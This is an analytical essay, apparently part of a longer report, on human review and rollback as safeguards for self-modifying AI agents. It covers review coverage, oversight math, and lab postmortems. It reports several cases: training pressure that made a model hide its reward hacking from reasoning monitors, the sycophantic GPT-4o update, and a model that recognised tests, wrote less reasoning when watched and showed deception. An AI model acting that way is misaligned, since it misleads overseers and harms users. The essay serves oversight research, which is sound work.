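The number of reviews with comments grew slightly faster than the number of reviewers, and the median reviewer wrote about three a month throughout. But people either approved nearly all the extra changes without comment or didn't review them, and the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. AI reviewed many of these changes instead, and its coverage rose from about 19% of changes to about 84%.

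AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from their first human review to acceptance than other changes of similar size by the same person, and the queue for commented reviews never returned to its earlier speed. Quality held up on the study's rough measures, as developers reversed no larger a share of their changes than before and AI-written changes weren't followed by unusually many bug fixes. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that such measures miss many defects and maintenance problems. The measures would also miss objective drift, because people reverse a change when something breaks, and skipping a permission check usually breaks nothing.

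This was one company, and its engineers were changing ordinary software, not the agent that helped them write it. The shortage of reviewers is likely to be worse for a self-modifying agent. One two-week run of the Darwin Gödel Machine produced about 41 working agents. At three commented reviews a month, one person would need more than a year to review them all. A full-time reviewer would be much faster than people with other work to do, but the run would still have to wait for the reviews.

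Public projects have gone further towards automatic review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) counted 33,596 agent-written changes in popular repositories. It reports that about 39% had a recorded review and about 16% had one involving a person. People may have read others without recording a review.

### Evidence that the agent can change

The quality of a review also depends on whether the evidence is accurate. Many developers read a model's written reasoning to check whether it is cheating. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on one of Google's language models, describes what the company found can happen if training interferes with that reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the relevant passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

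In a small training run, separate from any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning as well. During the run, words connected with objective hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty probably caused the drop in mentions, since they stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning.

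As a rough calculation, suppose the model hacks 100 times in some period at the start, and the number of hacks rises in line with the signs of hacking in its solutions. About 11 of the first 100 hacks would then be silent, compared with about 46 of 126 later. A reviewer who counted suspicious words would see an improvement even though silent hacking had roughly quadrupled.

Nobody intended this result, and a self-modifying agent could produce it even without a penalty on its reasoning. If reviewers reject versions whose logs look bad, the process favours versions with cleaner logs, whether or not they behave better. Node 114 had cleaner logs but the same fault, and people learned from its code change how this had happened. Reviewers therefore need some evidence that the agent can't edit, such as the exact difference between two snapshots or a record of actions kept by another program.

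Anthropic built its automatic check on a similar principle. The model that judges each command gets the user's messages and the commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic says this keeps the agent's explanations from leading to a bad decision, and that the check performed worse when the model also received the agent's messages and tool results. A human reviewer could similarly read the description of an edit only after forming a view of the edit itself.

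A changed aim is harder to find than a bug because the reviewer may not know what to look for. An *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's internal activity, may help. Developers often make the oracle from a copy of the model they want to examine. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues that exposes a problem with using a copy.

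The researchers trained one oracle from a model fixated on Italian food and another from a model fixated on military submarines. Each oracle detected the other model's fixation but tended to miss the one it shared with its source model. Tests with twenty more models, each with a secret word, showed the same pattern.

Planted fixations are much simpler than an aim that develops gradually, and the experiment didn't involve human reviewers. But the result gives operators a good reason to keep the founder's snapshot even if they never expect to run it again. If training has changed an agent's weights, an oracle made from the latest version may have inherited the change it is supposed to find. An oracle made from the founder would not have that change, though it would share any fault the founder already had.

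### Judgements without an answer key

Even with accurate evidence and enough time, reviewers may disagree about whether a change is an improvement. An agent that asks fewer questions might be drifting, or it might have learned to skip questions that annoy people needlessly. A test can settle this only if someone has first decided what the agent should do.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured agreement on a similarly open question: which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. A language model wrote the proposals. Four experienced researchers scored each group of proposals independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

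Before discussion, researchers agreed with each other an estimated 53% of the time, not far above guessing. Agreement was 68% for judgements they made after discussion and with strong confidence. Some of the original disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because one person had misread the proposal.

The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, chosen because confident researchers had scored one at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. Estimated human agreement on these pairs is 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference 60% of the time.

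The 17-point gap is less certain than it looks, because the models' scores have a margin of about 10 points either way. The human figure is also an estimate, based on a score for each proposal from a researcher in the other discussion pair, who may not have seen both proposals. On the 50 pairs of proposals where one other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

These figures measure agreement, not correctness, and research proposals differ greatly from code edits. They still give some idea of what to expect when reviewers judge whether a change is wise. People disagreed on roughly a quarter of the pairs even after the researchers had selected clear cases. For important decisions, it would make sense to have two people judge the change separately and then discuss it, which should at least expose misreadings but doubles the workload.

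### Why the latest change is not enough

A reviewer who sees only the latest edit and its effect can approve every step of a slow drift, just as an automatic gate can. Even a careful reviewer may do this, because rejecting every slightly odd edit would stop the search.

The invented lineage can illustrate how much the comparison matters. Suppose the reviewer sees how two versions behave in 20 randomly chosen situations where the founder would ask permission. She objects only if they differ in three or more, because one or two differences could be a quirk. The versions skip 0, 2, 5, 9, 15 and 24 checks in 100, and each skips every check its parent skipped.

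| Version under review | Chance she objects, compared with its parent | Chance she objects, compared with the founder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 2% | 8% |
| 4 | 4% | 27% |
| 5 | 12% | 60% |
| 6 | 27% | 89% |

The reviewer has about a 60% chance of approving all five edits if she compares each version with its parent, but only about a 3% chance if she compares each with the founder. She is equally attentive and looks at the same number of situations in both cases.

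When she compares the latest version with the founder, she needs to look at behaviour as well as code. The median AI-written change at the company that He and colleagues studied was 66 lines long. After 40 edits of that size, the latest version could differ from the founder by more than 2,600 lines, nearly all of them legitimate. Developers in Singh and colleagues' trial readily accepted wrong revisions to complex code, so few people would find the five lines that matter.

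Showing the reviewer what the two versions do in the same situations avoids this, but somebody has to choose the situations. If none of them calls for permission, the comparison with the founder won't show whether the later version still asks for it. The comparison also flags every intended change in behaviour, so the reviewer has to keep a list of accepted differences and check occasionally that it hasn't grown too long.

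### How often to stop

Reviews take time, and so do the generations that a search throws away when a review finds a fault. A similar problem arises with long computations, which have to save their work in case the computer crashes. John Young published a simple solution in 1974. Let $C$ be the time it takes to save, $T$ the time between saves, and $M$ the average time between crashes. Saving adds a fraction $C/T$ to the running time. A crash destroys, on average, the work of half an interval, which adds $T/2M$. The total is

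$$\frac{C}{T}+\frac{T}{2M},$$

and it is smallest at $T=\sqrt{2CM}$, where the two terms are equal.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of the time lost to human checkpoints. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each review delays the search by the length of $C=2$ generations, and a fault that reviewers should object to arises once every $M=50$ generations on average. A run of the Darwin Gödel Machine makes 80 children in two weeks, or about one every four hours, so $C=2$ would mean a delay of roughly eight hours.

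A crash is obvious at once, but a fault in an agent stays hidden until the next review. If the reviewers then return to the last version they approved, they lose the whole interval of $T$ generations and not just half of it. The cost is $C/T+T/M$, which is smallest at $T=10$:

$$\frac{2}{10}+\frac{10}{50}=0.40.$$

So for every 100 generations that the search runs, it throws away 20 and spends the time of another 20 waiting for reviews.

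An archive of every version reduces this loss. Once the reviewers know what the fault is, they can test stored versions for it and return to the last one without it. A binary search of 14 versions takes about four tests. On average the fault arises halfway through the interval, so they lose only $T/2$ generations. Young's formula then applies again, giving a best interval of about 14 generations and an overhead of about 28%.

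Both figures assume that reviewers catch every fault. If they catch a share $p$, and each review is an independent chance, a fault lasts through $1/p$ reviews on average. With the archive, the cost becomes

$$\frac{C}{T}+\left(\frac{1}{p}-\frac{1}{2}\right)\frac{T}{M}.$$

| Where the search returns to | Share of faults caught per review | Best interval, in generations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last reviewed version | All | 10 | 40% |
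| Just before the fault | All | 14 | 28% |
| Just before the fault | Half | 8 | 49% |

Less reliable reviewers therefore have to review more often, which is a problem because Anthropic's testers got worse as requests accumulated. At those testers' catch rate of 13.6%, the formula gives a best interval of about four generations and an overhead of slightly more than 100%. The search would discard roughly half of its generations and spend just as long waiting for reviews. The approximation is crude at that catch rate because one rollback could remove several faults, and a proper review should catch much more than a glance at a permission request. But improving the reviews clearly helps more than fine-tuning their frequency. Catching all faults instead of half reduces the overhead by 21 percentage points, while reviewing every 10 generations instead of every 14 adds less than two.

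The weakest assumption is probably that each review has an independent chance of catching a fault. A second review may catch a fault that the first reviewer missed because she was tired, but if nothing she was shown reveals the fault, later reviews of the same material will miss it too, and stopping more often only adds delay. Drift is a partial exception when reviewers compare the current system with the founder, because the difference grows between reviews and each review is more likely to catch it than the last.

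Review also causes less delay when only putting a version into use has to wait for approval. In a sandbox, the search can continue while people review a snapshot. Suppose the reviewers catch everything and start on the newest version as soon as they finish the previous one. A fault then arises about one generation before a review begins, and the reviewers report it two generations after they begin. That wastes 3 generations in every 50, or 6%, but it requires people to review continuously. An agent that modifies itself while it serves customers can work this way only if an approved version serves them. The delay can also be far longer than two generations, as when an AI laboratory pauses its own training for weeks.

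## Records from deployed systems and AI laboratories

AI companies use all three safeguards on their own products. Unlike experiments, their records show how this works with real users and commercial deadlines.

But people made these updates, often with AI help, and the systems did not modify themselves. As one sign of how much AI helps, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025.

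The records also can't show how often the safeguards fail, because companies mostly write about faults that users have noticed. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and it published a detailed account of one reversal. If another update had changed the model's behaviour without drawing complaints, there would probably be no account of it.

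### An agreeable model that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it later reversed. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried to please people even when this was bad for them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

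OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

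In a hypothetical example, the main signal gives a frank answer a score of 8 and a flattering one 6, while the signal from users' clicks gives them 5 and 9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the frank answer scores 7.7 overall and the flattering one 6.3. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the frank answer scores 6.8 and the flattering one 7.2. Training then favours flattery, even though neither signal's scores have changed.

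The update went through several gates before release.

| Gate | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests of ability, chat and personality | Generally good | None tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Did not stop the release | Mostly covered harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | Relied on clicks, preferences and usage |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy |

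The user trial was a weaker check than it seemed because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback the update had trained the model on. A model trained to win approval tends to do well in a trial that measures approval, even if its answers are no better.

Only OpenAI's expert testers noticed a sign of the problem. They were experienced model designers who spent a long time with each new model and knew the company's written standard for its behaviour, which discourages sycophancy. They did much better than the people in Anthropic's experiment with permission requests, most of whom approved a dangerous command. But OpenAI gave more weight to users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

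The decision looks worse in hindsight than it may have at the time. "Slightly off" is a vague complaint, and OpenAI gives no figures for how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out well. If they often had, stopping a release each time would have blocked many good updates.

### How OpenAI reversed the update

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI edited the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users therefore had the new model for about three days before the first countermeasure, and some had it for about five days in total. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first and shorter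 of OpenAI's accounts.

The prompt edit used written instructions to undo the change, while the rollback restored the earlier version in full. Using both made sense because the edit limited the harm while engineers completed the rollback, which was slower but more reliable. Neither could retract advice that users had already received.

OpenAI then began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. It also said that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality would now block a release, even if the only evidence was an indirect measure or a tester's impression. The new tests cover the fault that had just occurred, but the blocking rule matters more because it lets people stop a release over a problem that nobody has yet learned to measure.

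This is the closest case here to objective drift. The model's behaviour shifted from serving users towards winning their approval, while the scores stayed good. The case also fits the definition of objective hacking, because the clicks were meant to measure helpfulness. But the shift came in a single update and was large enough for people to notice within days. The same shift spread over ten updates might have drawn far fewer complaints.

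### Weeks of lost quality at Anthropic

Faults that reduce quality only slightly, or only for some users, can last much longer. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describe six changes that worsened its Claude models or its coding agent, Claude Code.

| What went wrong | Introduced | First fix or reversal | Days |
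|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray foreign characters and syntax errors in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Faulty selection of the next word | 25 August 2025 | 4 September | 10 |
| Claude Code reasoned less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Claude Code lost its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
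| A length limit made Claude Code worse at coding | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The three faults of 2025 were in the infrastructure that runs the models. The first initially affected 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work among its servers made this fault much more common, and in the worst hour, two days later, 16% of requests were misrouted. Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August because the complaints persisted and became more frequent.

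A rough calculation shows how hard the fault was to detect by testing. Suppose a model normally succeeds at half its tasks and always fails when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misdirected, its success rate falls by 0.4 percentage points, and each version must be tested on about 125,000 independent tasks for that difference to equal two standard errors. At 16%, the rate falls by 8 points, and about 310 tasks are enough. The real loss per request was probably smaller, because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

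The harm was also uneven, which an average hides. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later requests in the same exchange tended to go there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message misdirected, and some had many.

Anthropic had relied on benchmarks, spot checks and releases to small groups first, and it concluded that it should also run quality tests continuously on the live system. More test tasks would not have helped if they ran on servers without the fault. Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the investigation, because engineers could not freely read the conversations that had gone wrong. Protecting privacy is worth this delay, but it makes a company more dependent on users to report faults.

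The third fault shows that removing an old change can break a system even when the change looks obsolete. In December 2024, engineers found that the software sometimes dropped the most probable next word, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround. They did not know that it had also been hiding a deeper bug, which sometimes gave completely wrong results.

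### Three changes to a coding agent

The 2026 faults are closer to self-modification. People made the changes, but they changed parts of the scaffold around the model that a self-modifying agent could also edit: a default setting, the handling of stored reasoning and a line in the system prompt.

In the first change, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning because the agent sometimes reasoned for so long that it appeared to freeze. The company knew from its tests that the lower setting gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Users soon said that the agent seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and after more complaints the company restored the earlier default.

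The second change contained a bug. If a session had been idle for over an hour, the software was supposed to clear Claude's older reasoning once to save money, but it cleared it again at every later turn. Claude kept working but increasingly lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repetitive. The code had passed several human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test and a period of use by staff. The fault appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

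The third change was an instruction for the model to keep its text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of testing found no regression. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did and used a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction.

These changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. The overlap also makes the effect of a rollback harder to judge. In early April, reversing only the second change would have left the first in place, and users would have kept complaining. Someone might then have concluded that the second change was harmless. Restoring the version from before 4 March would have removed both.

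Users again provided the key evidence. Anthropic credits people who sent feedback or posted examples that its engineers could reproduce. The company had promised more sensitive tests in 2025, but in 2026 its tests again failed at first to reproduce what users reported. This failure differed somewhat from the earlier one because the company could immediately rule out the infrastructure, where the earlier bugs had been.

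Anthropic also used its old code changes to test an automatic reviewer. It gave two models the changes that had introduced the reasoning bug, along with the related code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. The trial covered only one bug, which the company already knew about, so it does not show how often the reviewer would raise false alarms. Archives are still useful for this kind of testing, because a fault that earlier reviewers missed is a realistic test for the next one.

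The company now plans to have more of its staff use the exact version that customers get. It will run a broad set of tests on every change to the system prompt, and any change that might reduce capability will go through a waiting period and then a gradual release. These measures are sensible against capability regression, but not against drift in behaviour that the tests don't cover.

None of these reversals, including OpenAI's, involved a deployed agent that had rewritten its own skills or code, so they do not show how well operators would reverse such an agent's changes. Doing so would probably be harder. Anthropic took weeks to separate three faults even with dated records of what its engineers had changed and why, and a self-modifying agent can produce dozens of versions in that time.

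### Holding back a finished model

AI laboratories also use human checkpoints between one model and the next. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The model reportedly showed more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

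Here, people stopped a model because of how it behaved, not because it lacked ability, so a gate that checked only ability might well have passed it. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, found it intelligent but less useful in many ways. This is one user's impression and doesn't establish that safety work made the model less useful.

A checkpoint also needs a rule for inconclusive evidence. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes how OpenAI handled a model the article calls Astra. After finding that the model was extremely good at hacking, OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests. In about half the tests, the model could tell it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that people were reading it. The testers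 told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it.

Under Wang and Qi's rule, a person decides when a measurement is missing. In this case people were already making the decision, and they didn't have the measurement either. A reviewer who approves whenever the tests reveal no clear fault will approve more readily as models get better at recognising tests. Waiting by default would delay a release whenever the evidence was inconclusive, which is a serious disadvantage when competitors are close behind.

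Competition can also lower the standards a system must meet. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's safety framework has since 2025 allowed the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. If companies respond to each other in this way, their standards could fall step by step, as they can when a gate compares each version only with the last.

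### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two measures in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One delays the *pretraining* of the company's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. The delay is meant to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said he would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

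The other measure applies after training. For 14 days, Anthropic will not use a new frontier model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though it may still use the model for alignment, security and safety work. Amodei calls this an experiment, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

The delay postpones the next model in the lineage, while the 14-day wait postpones a new model's part in producing its successor. That gives people a chance to find a fault before later models inherit it. But a waiting period is a full human checkpoint only if someone must approve what happens at the end. The 14 days could be valuable if used for good testing, but without a defined test they would only postpone the problem.

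The wait could take up much of each model's useful life. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If each had counted as a new frontier model and a new one arrived every five or six weeks, the newest model would have been unavailable for capabilities research 33–40% of the time. The loss to research would be smaller than this suggests, because researchers could keep using the previous model.

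The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December 2026 that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of a six-week delay. The estimate doesn't cover the 14-day wait. The postponement is shorter than the delay probably because other research can continue while one large training run is held up, just as a search can continue in a sandbox while people review a snapshot.

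Amodei nevertheless called six weeks substantial, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both judgements can be right, since his is about a company's lead over its rivals and the other is about when dangerous capabilities arrive. How much safer the next model will be is a separate question, which depends on how Anthropic uses the time.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written on behalf of the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the group thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. On this view, the main problem is the idea that companies or a single country can make enough time for safety on their own.

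Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't check either measure. Anthropic chose the original date, and it decides when its safety work is good enough and which research counts as safety rather than capabilities. The blog accepts that some delay took place, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But the objection is still sound, because a company that reviews itself can change the test, the deadline and the verdict.

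### How much changes between reviews

A fixed pause also covers more development if development speeds up. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

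On Anthropic's own benchmark index, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that a faster increase in computing power had not caused the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with much uncertainty. People still directed the research and used AI mainly as an assistant, so AI was not yet improving itself alone, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

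If a company reviews its models every three months and the pace of progress doubles, each review has to cover what used to take six months. Under METR's range, each review would cover what used to take roughly four to nine months. Reviewing more often only partly helps if each review still takes as long as before. In the earlier review-spacing calculation with an archive and perfect reviewers, doubling the pace raises the lowest possible overhead from about 28% to 40%.

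These figures measure ability, so they don't show whether the models' aims or limits also changed faster. METR noted that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. The earlier period might also have been unusually slow. But the estimate could prove too low if AI takes over more of the research. Employees informally estimated that AI sped up their own work by about 12 times on average, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence.

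Anthropic's technical report on its model Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7 times. Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with private data and found that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

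Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. The second reason is serious because publishing the evidence could speed up the development that reviewers are trying to keep pace with. A second group of reviewers with the same confidential access could check METR's conclusions without that risk.
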